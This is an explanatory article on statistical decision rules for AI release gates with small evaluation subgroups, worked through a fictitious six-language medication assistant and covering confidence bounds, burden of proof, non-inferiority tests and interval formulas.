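# Statistical decision rules for release gates when evaluation subgroups are small

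## What a release gate decides, and why small subgroups make it hard

A release gate is a rule for deciding, from evaluation results, whether to release an AI system, hold it, or restrict its use. Whoever is responsible for the system sets the rule before the test runs, so that nobody can change the standard after seeing the scores. A team that follows NVIDIA's *Implementing Quality Gates*, the manual for one release-gate tool, first writes a policy file. The file lists the benchmarks to use and how far a new model may fall below the old one on each (for example, one percentage point on a general-knowledge exam). The software then compares the two models and returns a verdict of go, no-go or inconclusive.

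The threshold is the worst true performance that the gate accepts, such as a failure rate of 10%. A subgroup is a set of test cases defined by user or input type, such as cases in one language or from patients with a particular disease. The requirement must hold for each subgroup separately, which causes most of the difficulty.

### A medication assistant in six languages

Take an assistant that answers questions about medication. The assistant is fictitious, and so are its results. Its developer requires a true failure rate below 10% in every language, shown with a one-sided 95% bound (a kind of safety limit, explained below). Graders mark each answer as acceptable or as a failure:

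| Language | Cases | Failures | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,200 | 60 | 5.0% |
| Spanish | 300 | 18 | 6.0% |
| Polish | 150 | 27 | 18.0% |
| Bengali | 90 | 6 | 6.7% |
| Yoruba | 40 | 1 | 2.5% |
| Quechua | 12 | 0 | 0.0% |
| All | 1,792 | 112 | 6.25% |

A gate based only on the overall rate in the bottom row would pass this assistant. English supplies two thirds of the cases, so that rate mostly reflects English and hides the 18% rate of bad answers for Polish speakers. It gives the smallest group no protection. If the assistant had failed all twelve Quechua questions, the overall rate would have risen only to 6.9%.

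Real models with nearly the same overall accuracy can have very different gaps between subgroups. *HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on medical questions in nine languages. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answered 65.0% of questions correctly overall, and Gemma-3-27B-it answered 65.3%. But Qwen's accuracy was 26.8 percentage points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six languages with more training data, while Gemma's was only 9.7 points lower.

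Whether such a gap exists depends on the system. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, put matched questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis to six models in English and in Hausa, a language of northern Nigeria and the Sahel. On a scale from −1 (actively harmful) to 2 (correct), five small models that run on local hardware averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. The sixth, a frontier model, fell only from 2.00 to 1.75. All six did well in English, so the English scores did not show which models would do much worse in Hausa.

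### How far a sample can mislead

The developer's requirement concerns the true failure rate, meaning the rate over all the medication questions that speakers of a language might ask. A test yields only the rate on the questions that somebody happened to include. The two have names in NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of work at the US standards institute: benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of test questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar ones. A release decision depends on the second. The difference that arises from the luck of the draw is sampling error. (All of this assumes that the test questions resemble the real ones. No calculation can rescue a test set that does not.)

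The usual yardstick for sampling error is the standard error, roughly the distance by which an observed rate misses the true one in a typical test. For a true failure rate *p* and *n* independent cases it is

√( *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n* )

The standard error of a measured failure rate shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases. Suppose the true failure rate were 6% in every language. With 300 Spanish cases, the standard error is √(0.06 × 0.94 / 300), or about 1.4 percentage points. With 1,200 English cases, it is 0.7 points. With 12 Quechua cases, it is 6.9 points, which is more than the failure rate itself. The developer would need 48 Quechua cases to halve that figure and 192 to halve it again.

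An assistant that truly fails one Quechua question in ten would still get all twelve right 28% of the time (0.9^12), so the perfect score in the table is weak evidence of a lower failure rate. For Polish, if the true failure rate were exactly 10%, the standard error on 150 cases would be 2.4 points. The observed 18% is more than three standard errors above 10%, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

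Questions that pass or fail together for a shared reason carry less information than the same number of independent questions. *Your AI Eval Isn't a Test. It's a Measurement* (2026), a practitioner's essay, simulates a test of 300 questions that draw on only 50 product records. A bad record tends to cause failures on every question that uses it, so the 300 questions carry about as much information as 113 independent ones.

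A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. A common shortcut takes about two standard errors on either side of the observed rate, which for English gives 3.8% to 6.2%. This shortcut is unreliable with only a dozen cases, but better formulas exist. The "95%" in a 95% confidence interval describes the method. If somebody repeated the test many times with fresh questions and computed the interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. Statisticians call that share the method's coverage. According to the essay, most stakeholders misread it as a 95% chance that this particular interval contains the true rate.

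A gate usually needs only one side of the interval, because the chance that a failure rate is lower than it looks is no reason to hold back an assistant. A one-sided 95% bound therefore applies the whole 5% allowance for error to the upper limit, which lies at or above the true failure rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. The same kind of shortcut gives an upper limit of about 6.0% for English and 7.2% for all languages together. When a score counts successes, the bound is a lower limit instead. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) describes a check that compares a one-sided lower bound on an agent's pass rate with a clinical target set in advance. The groups tested had between 60 and 150 cases, and one clinical subgroup, patients with a cancer of the bile ducts inside the liver, had 25.

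AI evaluation practice lags behind this textbook material. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a survey of over 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which report any statistics. Arawjo also finds virtually no guidance on methods for tests with fewer than 100 cases. Three of the six languages in the table have fewer than 100 cases.

### Where the small numbers come from

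Ordinary sampling can easily produce a test set with only twelve Quechua cases, without any carelessness. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, analysed 686,722 conversations that people worldwide had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot in mid-2024. Languages in which models scored poorly generally appeared less than a hundredth as often as English. This was true even of Arabic, and African languages were effectively absent. At that ratio, a test set with 1,200 English questions drawn from live traffic contains at most about 12 in such a language.

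Other logs are less extreme but still lopsided. *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of 142,808 conversations from five chatbot platforms, is 61.8% English and 18.0% Japanese, so the other 93 languages make up about a fifth of the conversations. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) sampled 600 conversations from a public chatbot archive, of which 76.3% were in English and about 142 were in all other languages combined.

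Daepp and Slaughter found English especially over-represented in countries whose main language the models handled badly. People there may switch to English because the assistant is poor in their own language. If so, the groups with the worst service also leave the fewest cases for detecting the problem, which could let it persist. However, their data cannot establish a cause, and models have improved since 2024.

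A developer can commission questions instead of waiting for users to ask them, but someone must still grade the answers, and grading medication advice in Yoruba requires knowledge of both pharmacology and Yoruba. Chen and colleagues had 23 physicians and other medical experts, who spent two years on a benchmark of 1,000 questions in each language. Expert grading of free-text answers covered only 15 questions in each of three languages, which they attribute to the difficulty of recruiting busy clinicians. Gabriel and colleagues wrote twelve English questions with Hausa counterparts, and two fluent speakers graded all 128 responses. Some of the results split by model, disease and question type rest on one or two observations, and Gabriel and colleagues ask readers to rely only on the pooled comparisons.

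Publicly funded evaluations face the same bottleneck. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report on a joint exercise in which government AI safety institutes tested two models in ten languages. Most languages had few annotators and little cross-checking. *Best Practice* (2026), published by the same group of institutes as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to balance statistical power against budget when choosing the number of test items.

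Subgroups shrink quickly when attributes are combined. If the developer also wants the requirement to hold for both sexes and five age bands, six languages become sixty subgroups, and the 40 Yoruba cases are split among ten Yoruba subgroups, an average of four in each. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a statistical toolbox for medical imaging, note that the number of such combinations grows rapidly and that some of them will be very small. They tried to draw 35 positive cases for each pairing of 11 diagnostic labels with five racial groups from 41,168 chest X-ray recordings, but some pairings had fewer than 35.

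Small subgroups also make the decision hard because some error rates use only part of the cases, so a subgroup that seems large enough overall can have very few cases for the error that matters most. Sensitivity, the share of actual disease cases that a system detects, is calculated only from sick patients, so adding healthy patients does not make it more precise. In the medication example, suppose the developer cared most about missed warnings of dangerous drug interactions, and one question in ten involved such an interaction. Only nine of the 90 Bengali cases would then count toward that error rate.

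Even a generous budget will not help much for some groups, because the evaluator may be unable to collect more questions. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of rare medical conditions, regional dialects and the legal terms of a single jurisdiction.

### Two errors and the people who bear them

Because of sampling error, a gate can pass a subgroup whose true performance is worse than the threshold (a false pass) or fail one whose true performance meets it (a false fail).

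Factories that inspect a sample from each batch of goods can make the same two errors. Inspectors call accepting a bad batch the consumer's risk and rejecting a good one the producer's risk, according to Minitab's *All statistics and graphs for Attributes Acceptance Sampling*, a help page for statistical software.

Those names fit the medication assistant less neatly, because both errors can harm people in small groups. A false pass does harm the consumer, such as a Polish speaker who reads a wrong dose and has no way to know that English speakers get better answers. A false fail wastes the developer's time and money, but it also harms Yoruba speakers, who go without a sound assistant while English speakers have theirs.

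With a fixed number of cases, nobody can reduce one error without increasing the other. Imagine two assistants, a good one that truly fails 5% of Yoruba questions and a bad one that fails 15%. Purely as an illustration, let a gate pass any assistant that stays at or below some count of failures. The binomial formula, which gives the probability of each possible count, yields these error rates:

| Cases | Failures allowed | Bad assistant passes | Good assistant fails |
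|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 4.9% | 32.3% |
| 40 | 4 | 26.3% | 4.8% |
| 160 | 15 | 2.5% | 0.7% |

On 40 questions, the good assistant fails two on average and the bad one fails six, but either can easily fail three or four. A limit strict enough to reject those results turns away many good assistants, while a looser one accepts many bad ones. On 160 questions, the averages are 8 and 24, and the likely results barely overlap, so both errors become less common.

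Whoever writes the gate has to choose which error to cap. The medication developer chose to cap false passes. Its gate requires a one-sided 95% bound below the threshold, which limits the chance of a false pass to 5% in each language, whatever the number of cases. The chance of a false fail is not capped. It is small for English, which has 1,200 cases, and higher for languages with fewer cases.

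## Stating what must be shown, and who must show it

The medication developer's 10% threshold is an absolute limit. A developer can also limit how far a group may fall behind a reference, which can be another group or the previous version of the same system. In the formulas below, *p* is a true failure rate and the margin is the largest acceptable loss against the reference. The margins are invented for illustration.

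| Requirement | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit | *p*(group) < threshold | Bengali failure rate below 10% |
| Gap limit | *p*(group) − *p*(reference group) < margin | Bengali less than 5 points worse than English |
| Loss limit | *p*(group, new) − *p*(group, old) < margin | Bengali less than 2 points worse than in the previous version |

An absolute limit caps how often the assistant gives a bad answer, which is what a Bengali speaker has most reason to care about. Testing it requires only Bengali data. But somebody has to justify the 10% figure, and the limit allows large gaps between languages, since an assistant that fails 1% of English questions and 9% of Bengali ones meets it.

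A gap limit suits decisions where unequal treatment is itself wrong, such as lending and hiring. Its main defect is that a developer can meet it by making results worse for the better-served group. In the test, the assistant failed 18% of Polish questions and 5% of English ones, a gap of 13 points. Raising the English failure rate to 15% would shrink the gap to 3 points and satisfy a 5-point margin without improving any Polish answers. Adding an absolute limit prevents this.

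Some gap limits also protect small groups poorly. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, discuss a formula that multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population. Quechua accounts for 12 of the 1,792 medication cases, or 0.7%, so even a gap of 50 points would count as about a third of a point under this formula.

A loss limit is often the easiest to apply, and NVIDIA's tool uses one. The old version serves as the standard, and both versions can answer the same questions, which removes much of the noise. The drawback is that the new version can pass with the same faults as the old one. If the previous assistant also failed 18% of Polish questions, this one could keep failing them at that rate and still pass.

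Small permitted losses can also add up. With a 2-point margin, five successive releases that each lose 1.9 points raise the failure rate from 5% to 14.5%, though each is within the margin. The drug-development literature calls this bio-creep. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated medical software that changes after approval and found that bio-creep occurred regularly under simple approval rules. One rule compares each update with the version now in use, so the standard can decline over time. Another compares each update with the first approved version, which keeps the standard fixed but allows later improvements to be lost.

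*TAME* (2026) reports a similar decline in a system that improves itself by editing its own prompt. In a stress test with small samples and no minimum gain, 7 of 10 runs at some point deployed a prompt that scored more than 0.02 below an earlier one. When edits were accepted only if they improved the score by at least one standard error, no run did this. The final improvement was about the same (0.034 against 0.037), with a third as many accepted edits.

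### The burden of proof

A gate also needs a default for cases the data cannot settle. Statisticians express this default as a null hypothesis, an assumption that the tester rejects only if the results would be very unlikely if it were true. By convention, "very unlikely" means a probability of 5% or less.

Under "hold unless shown safe", the null hypothesis is that the group breaches the threshold, and the developer must produce the data to reject it. Under "release unless shown harmful", the null hypothesis is that the group meets the threshold, and whoever opposes the release must produce the data. The Bengali result was 6 failures in 90 cases:

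| | Hold unless shown safe | Release unless shown harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | True failure rate is 10% or more | True failure rate is 10% or less |
| Chance of such a result at a true rate of exactly 10% | 6 or fewer failures: 19% | 6 or more failures: 90% |
| Null hypothesis rejected at 5%? | No | No |
| Decision | Hold | Release |

At a true failure rate of 10%, 90 questions produce 9 failures on average, so 6 would not be unusual. The data therefore reject neither hypothesis, and whether Bengali speakers get the assistant depends only on the default. The developer would have needed 4 or fewer failures to show safety, and an opponent would have needed 15 or more to show harm. Any count from 5 to 14 leads to a hold if the developer must show safety, but a release if an opponent must show harm.

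Both hypotheses become harder to reject with fewer cases, which helps the developer under "release unless shown harmful". If an assistant's true failure rate is 20%, twice the threshold, this rule would release it less than 1% of the time after a test of 300 questions, 18% of the time after 90, and 79% of the time after 12, because showing harm on 12 questions would take at least four failures. A developer could therefore improve its chances of a release by testing less. "Hold unless shown safe" removes that incentive because its 5% cap on false passes also holds for small tests.

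Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare the two defaults for a loss limit. Let *D* be the measured change in a group's score (negative for a loss), SE its standard error and *M* the margin. The conditions for release are:

- Release unless shown harmful: *D* + 1.645 × SE ≥ −*M*
- Hold unless shown safe: *D* − 1.645 × SE ≥ −*M*

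The formulas differ only in one sign. More noise makes release easier with the plus sign and harder with the minus sign. In the worked example, an update truly lowers the score by 0.20, the margin is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. The probability of releasing this update is 0.558 under the plus-sign rule and 0.00083 under the minus-sign rule.

In a harder simulated case, the true loss (0.022) was barely beyond the margin (0.020) and the single group had 512 cases. "Release unless shown harmful" released the update in 92.7% of trials, and an exact version of "hold unless shown safe" released it in 2.9%. A gate that only checked whether the measured loss was within the margin, with no allowance for noise, released it in 41%.

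The argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that the developer decides how much to test, while users suffer from false passes. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a gate that applies this default fully, counting any unmeasured check as failed.

The argument against requiring proof before release is that a false fail does harm, though the harm is smallest when an older version can stay in service. Zhang and colleagues' procedure relies on having an older version, which it returns whenever the evidence falls short. Quechua speakers waiting for their first assistant have no older version, so a rule that demands proof from twelve cases will prolong their wait.

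### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

Failing to reject a hypothesis of equality does not show that two things are equal. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The calculated sample size was 1,800 patients, but the investigators enrolled 100, which gave them a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they considered worthwhile existed. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

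The medication developer could make the same mistake with Bengali and English. The observed gap is 1.7 points. The standard error of a gap between two separate groups combines both standard errors:

√( SE₁² + SE₂² ) = √( 2.6² + 0.6² ) ≈ 2.7 points

The gap is smaller than its standard error, so it is not significant. But a rough 90% interval, 1.645 standard errors to either side, runs from −2.8 to 6.1 points. The data are therefore compatible with Bengali being slightly better than English, and also with a gap wider than the 5-point margin.

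A non-inferiority test is the right way to show that a gap or loss is acceptably small. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, defines the null hypothesis as the new drug being worse than the established one by the margin or more. To reject it, the upper confidence limit for the loss must lie below the margin. This applies the "hold unless shown safe" rule to a comparison. For Bengali, the upper limit of 6.1 points exceeds the 5-point margin, so the developer has not shown non-inferiority to English. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) applies the method to prediction models, where a candidate that is simpler or cheaper than its predecessor may not need to be more accurate.

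An equivalence test covers both directions, usually through two one-sided tests. The null hypotheses are that the difference is +*M* or more and that it is −*M* or less, and the tester claims equivalence only after rejecting both. With each test at the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% interval lies between −*M* and +*M*. The Bengali interval passes at the lower end, because −2.8 is above −5, but fails at the upper end. The lower test is of little use in a gate for medication answers, since better Bengali answers are no reason to hold a release. An equivalence test is useful where a gap in either direction would be a breach.

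Drug regulators stress that careless measurement tends to blur differences, which makes a worse treatment look non-inferior in a test against a margin. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft for consultation, warns that such deficiencies can make a comparison uninterpretable. Easy questions can have the same effect in an AI evaluation. If the old and new versions both answer nearly everything correctly, the measured loss will be small even when the new version is much worse on hard questions.

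### Who bears the burden in actual rules

Several published methods put the burden of proof on whoever claims a system is unfair. Ferrara and colleagues start from the null hypothesis that a group receives favourable decisions at exactly the same rate as everyone else, and the auditor declares a violation only after rejecting it. They object to fixed limits on the measured gap because these treat a group of 10 people like one of 10,000. In data on criminal defendants, a fixed limit of 0.1 flagged small groups whose intervals were too wide to support any conclusion.

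This protects organisations against false accusations. But as a release gate, it would pass the groups with the least data, some of which are too small for it ever to flag. Because the null hypothesis is exact equality, the tolerated gap also depends on sample size instead of harm. In census data on income, for example, the procedure flagged a large group whose gap was within the fixed limit.

A fair-lending proposal avoids this second problem by testing against a stated limit. Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-SR117*, describe a way for a bank to prove facts about its credit model to a supervisor without revealing the model or its customers' data. One such fact is the gap in approval rates between white and nonwhite mortgage applicants. The supervisor flags the model only if

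measured gap > limit + 1.645 × SE

so the gap must exceed the limit by more than noise would plausibly explain. In simulations with a limit of 5 points, the rule flagged a model exactly at the limit about 5% of the time, whatever the number of applications. Its ability to catch real breaches varied enormously. It flagged a true gap of 7 points in 12.8% of trials with 1,024 applications and in 88.7% with 32,768. A bank that escapes a flag on a small batch has therefore shown very little. Since a flag leads to follow-up and not directly to a penalty, a supervisor could reasonably accept more false alarms than this rule allows.

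*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses the same default to test whether a language model has lost accuracy after compression. The original and compressed versions answer the same questions, and an exact one-sided McNemar test compares them. The test uses only the "flips", the questions that exactly one version gets right, because the other questions carry no information about which version is better. If the two versions are equally accurate, each flip is equally likely to favor either one, and the binomial formula gives the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one.

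Testing both versions of a model on the same questions can reveal a small loss in accuracy. Storing part of the working memory of Llama-3.3 70B at lower precision reduced its accuracy on 20,282 questions from 57.15% to 56.87%, a loss of 0.3 points. Only the original was right on 453 questions, and only the modified version on 395. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven, in that direction, 2.5% of the time. The standard error of the loss is 0.14 points because both versions answered the same questions. If each had answered its own separate set, the standard error would be about 0.49 points, and the loss would be too small to distinguish from noise.

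The evidence for this loss is not overwhelming. Kübler and colleagues combine results across benchmarks in three ways and flag a model if any of the three tests rejects at 5%, which guarantees only that the false alarm rate is at most 15%. Two of the three tests rejected here, but none would have if a total false alarm rate of 5% had been divided equally among them.

Because the null hypothesis is equal accuracy, the method amounts to "release unless shown harmful", and Kübler and colleagues acknowledge that a version that barely passes may still be slightly worse. This hardly matters with 20,282 questions but matters a great deal with 90. About 4% of questions flipped in the Llama comparison, so 90 Bengali questions would yield about four flips at that rate. Even if all four went against the new version, a fair coin would produce the same result 6% of the time, so the test would not flag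 it.

Paired data work equally well with the opposite default. For the Llama model, the one-sided 95% bound on the loss is roughly 0.29 + 1.645 × 0.14, or 0.5 points. The model would therefore pass a non-inferiority gate with a one-point margin, even though Kübler and colleagues' test detects a loss. The two results are consistent because a real loss can be small enough to accept.

Kübler and colleagues also recommend dropping questions that are unlikely to flip, which removed almost half of one 12,032-question benchmark. This saves money but proportionally increases the measured loss, so a margin set in percentage points for the full test no longer applies to the trimmed one.

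### Justifying the number, and fixing it first

The best basis for a threshold or margin is the harm a failure would cause, and drug regulation has the most developed method for reasoning from that harm. The FDA guidance distinguishes two margins. The larger margin is the established drug's entire benefit over a placebo, since a new drug that lost all of it might be useless. The smaller margin is the greatest loss of that benefit that is clinically acceptable.

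The guidance illustrates this with reteplase, a drug for heart attacks that the FDA compared with the older streptokinase. In earlier trials, streptokinase had lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1. The FDA cautiously used the lower limit and required a new drug to preserve at least half of that benefit, which set the margin at 1.05 points. Reteplase met it. The 2.1 came from data, but the decision to preserve half was a judgement about how many extra deaths would be tolerable. The European draft adds that such a fraction is not a clinical justification by itself. Somebody has to consider what the lost benefit would mean for patients, and the draft recommends consulting experts or patient representatives.

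Current practice offers another starting point. If a pharmacists' telephone line gave bad advice in 4% of calls, the medication developer would have to explain why a 10% rate was good enough for people who could ring the line instead. For people with no such line, the system should be compared with whatever they would otherwise do. The previous version of a system is the most convenient reference, but its record shows only what users have tolerated so far.

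The smallest difference a test can detect is a poor basis for choosing a margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, defines the margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice. It sets the margin for accuracy at 2 points, and notes that this is also the smallest margin a paired comparison could show. These two criteria may give different margins. Under the European draft, investigators who cannot rule out a relevant loss with a trial of feasible size should admit that rather than adopt a margin because they can achieve it.

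Small subgroups make it tempting to raise the failure threshold until the data can pass. Twelve perfect Quechua answers cannot show a failure rate below 10%, but they would pass a threshold of 25%, because an assistant that failed a quarter of the time would get all twelve right only 3% of the time (0.75^12). A wrong dose would be just as dangerous under the higher threshold. Uddin and colleagues make a related point about their own system, where a flawless proof of compliance with a loose limit gives false assurance.

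Fixing the threshold before the test prevents the developer from choosing one to suit the results. Suppose the developer saw the 6 Bengali failures first and then chose a threshold of 13%. At a true failure rate of 13%, six or fewer failures in 90 would occur only 4% of the time, so Bengali would pass. But the 5% cap on false passes holds only if the threshold does not depend on the results. A developer who can always raise the threshold far enough will pass every group. The European draft strongly discourages changing a margin afterwards, even for good reasons, because it is hard to convince anyone that the data did not prompt the change. Zhang and colleagues extend the rule to the choice of groups and scoring methods, which a developer could adjust just as easily.

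The plan should also state known trade-offs. For example, a developer may want to accept slightly worse answers from a much faster version. The FDA guidance allows a larger clinical margin for a drug shown to have an important advantage, such as better safety. The European draft does not let investigators widen the margin for an advantage they only expect. They should instead name that advantage in advance and test for it separately.

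## Computing an interval that can be trusted at small sample sizes

A gate compares its threshold with a one-sided 95% bound, which several formulas can produce. The formulas give nearly the same result with hundreds of cases, but with a few dozen, the choice of formula can determine whether a language passes.

### Four formulas for a failure rate

Let *k* be the number of failures, *n* the number of cases and *r* = *k*/*n* the observed failure rate. Let *z* = 1.645, the number of standard errors that leaves 5% of a normal distribution on one side.

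| Method | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| Wald | *r* + *z* √( *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* ) |
| Wilson | [ *r* + *z*²/2*n* + *z* √( *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ) |
| Clopper–Pearson | the true rate at which *k* or fewer failures would occur exactly 5% of the time |
| Jeffreys | the 95th percentile of a Beta(*k* + ½, *n* − *k* + ½) distribution |

The Wald bound, a common shortcut, calculates its standard error from the observed rate. If that rate is low by chance, the bound is too low both because the rate is low and because the standard error is small. Wilson's formula avoids this by calculating the standard error from a candidate true rate instead. Its upper bound is the candidate rate that is 1.645 of its own standard errors above the observed rate.

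Clopper–Pearson, which statisticians often call the exact method, uses the binomial probabilities without approximation. Jeffreys is a Bayesian method. It starts from a prior, a distribution of plausible rates before the test, and updates it with the results. The Jeffreys prior has the same effect as adding half a failure and half a success to the results.

For four of the six languages, the formulas give these bounds:

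| Method | Spanish (18 of 300) | Bengali (6 of 90) | Yoruba (1 of 40) | Quechua (0 of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 8.3% | 11.0% | 6.6% | 0.0% |
| Jeffreys | 8.6% | 12.0% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Wilson | 8.7% | 12.4% | 10.5% | 18.4% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 8.8% | 12.7% | 11.3% | 22.1% |

Under every formula, Spanish passes at the 10% threshold and Bengali fails. Yoruba passes under Wald and Jeffreys but fails under Wilson and Clopper–Pearson. Using a flat prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, raises the Bayesian bound for Yoruba from 9.4% to 11.1%, which is above the threshold. A developer who picks the formula after seeing the results can therefore decide whether a borderline group like Yoruba passes, so the formula belongs in the plan along with the threshold.

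With 40 questions, the Wald and Jeffreys bounds fall below 10% if the assistant fails at most one, while the other two do so only if it fails none. An assistant with a true failure rate of 10% will fail at most one question in 8.0% of tests, so the Wald and Jeffreys formulas exceed the developer's 5% cap on false passes. It will fail none in 1.5% of tests, so the other two formulas meet the cap.

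The stricter rule, which allows no failures, rejects good assistants more often. An assistant that truly fails 5% of Yoruba questions would pass 13% of the time under this rule, compared with 40% if one failure were allowed.

Wilson's formula is also an approximation, and it can exceed the 5% cap on false passes. With 25 cases and no failures, its upper bound is 9.8%, so the group passes the 10% threshold. But an assistant with a true failure rate of exactly 10% would have a 7.2% chance of producing that result. Of the four methods, only Clopper–Pearson keeps false passes at or below 5% for every sample size and threshold.

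Most software prints two-sided intervals, which split the 5% error probability between the two ends. The upper end of the usual 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for Yoruba is therefore 13.2%, while the one-sided 95% bound is 11.3%. To get the one-sided bound, the developer has to request a 90% interval and use its upper end.

### When nothing has failed

The Wald formula gives no usable interval for Quechua. All twelve answers were correct, so the observed failure rate and its standard error are both zero. The interval therefore has no width, which would mean that twelve correct answers prove the assistant never fails.

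The exact bound is easy to derive in this case. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 12 cases this gives 22.1%. Taking logarithms of the first equation gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which leaves

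*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The rule of three puts the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* cases without a failure. It gives 25% for 12 cases, 7.5% for 40 (the exact figure is 7.2%) and 1.0% for 300. The approximation is always slightly above the exact bound, so it is conservative.

The bootstrap, a popular alternative, has the same defect as Wald. It draws many new samples from the observed cases, with replacement, and uses the spread of their averages to set the interval. If the original sample contains no failures, neither does any resample. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), on comparing language models, points out that the interval then has zero width, and that a zero standard error in a sample does not prove zero variation in the population.

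### How the formulas perform in simulations

A simulation can measure coverage because the experimenter sets the true rate and can count how many intervals contain it.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulated language-model evaluations to measure how often different intervals contain the true accuracy. The Wald interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 100% and, for each one, generated 200 tests at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Wald and bootstrap intervals contained the true accuracy too rarely. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and flat-prior Bayesian intervals came close to their nominal coverage at every size,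 and Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

This design favors the Bayesian and Wald intervals. The Bayesian intervals use as their prior the same flat distribution that the true accuracies were drawn from. The Wald interval benefits from averaging over all accuracies, because many are near 50%, where it works fairly well. A release gate usually deals with failure rates near zero instead.

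Arawjo weighted the extremes more heavily. The simulations behind evalstats, Arawjo's Python package for analysing small evaluations, used twelve true pass rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 repetitions for each combination of pass rate and sample size. The 95% intervals had these coverage rates:

| Method | 15 cases | All sizes tested | Worst single setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 69.1% | 82.6% | 16.6% |
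| Bootstrap (percentile) | 69.4% | 82.5% | 16.6% |
| Jeffreys | 96.3% | 95.6% | 89.0% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 98.6% | 97.6% | 95.0% |

Much of the Wald interval's poor coverage arises because the interval has zero width when a test contains no failures. At a true failure rate of 2%, this happens in 74% of tests with 15 cases. Coverage improves slowly as cases are added, and was still 91.3% at 100 cases.

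Arawjo also drew small random samples from the results of real benchmarks and treated the score on the full benchmark as the truth. Coverage was 90.6% for Wald, 91.0% for the bootstrap, 95.8% for Wilson and 97.5% for Clopper–Pearson. The shortfalls in coverage were smaller than in the artificial extreme cases, but the methods ranked in the same order.

Based on these results, Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 cases. The smooth bootstrap, a variant that adds a little random noise to each resample, reached its target on continuous and rubric scores, but its intervals became too wide. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) tries another fix, adding imaginary cases before resampling. For a simple failure rate, there is little reason to fix the bootstrap because Wilson's one-line formula is available.

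The same problem occurs in clinical audits. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) compared two models of intensive care mortality across 158 patient subgroups. In simulations with subgroups of 10 to 500 patients, Wald intervals had imperfect coverage, and there were too many detections in small samples.

Bowyer et al. and Arawjo both recommend the Wilson interval for a single pass rate and consider Clopper–Pearson too cautious. However, they evaluated two-sided intervals, mostly by how close average coverage came to the target. A developer who has promised to cap false passes at 5% needs a one-sided guarantee that holds whatever the true pass rate is. That is a good reason to accept Clopper–Pearson's extra width, which averaged about 10% in Arawjo's simulations.

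Many evaluations grade answers on a scale rather than as pass or fail. For these, Arawjo recommends a "logit-t" interval, which computes the limits on a log-odds scale and converts them back, so they cannot fall outside the range of possible scores. On continuous scores, its lowest coverage was 90.4%, compared with 37.6% for the ordinary t-interval.

### Comparing two versions or two groups

When an old and a new version answer the same questions, the Wald interval for the difference collapses if there are no flips. The Bonett–Price interval prevents this by adding one imaginary flip in each direction. If the new version alone fails *b* questions and the old version alone fails *c*, let

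*B* = (*b* + 1)/(*n* + 2) and *C* = (*c* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

The upper bound on the loss is then

*B* − *C* + *z* √( ( *B* + *C* − (*B* − *C*)² ) / (*n* + 2) )

Suppose both versions of the medication assistant fail exactly the same questions among the 90 in Bengali. The upper bound on the loss is still 2.5 percentage points, so this result would not meet a 2-point loss limit.

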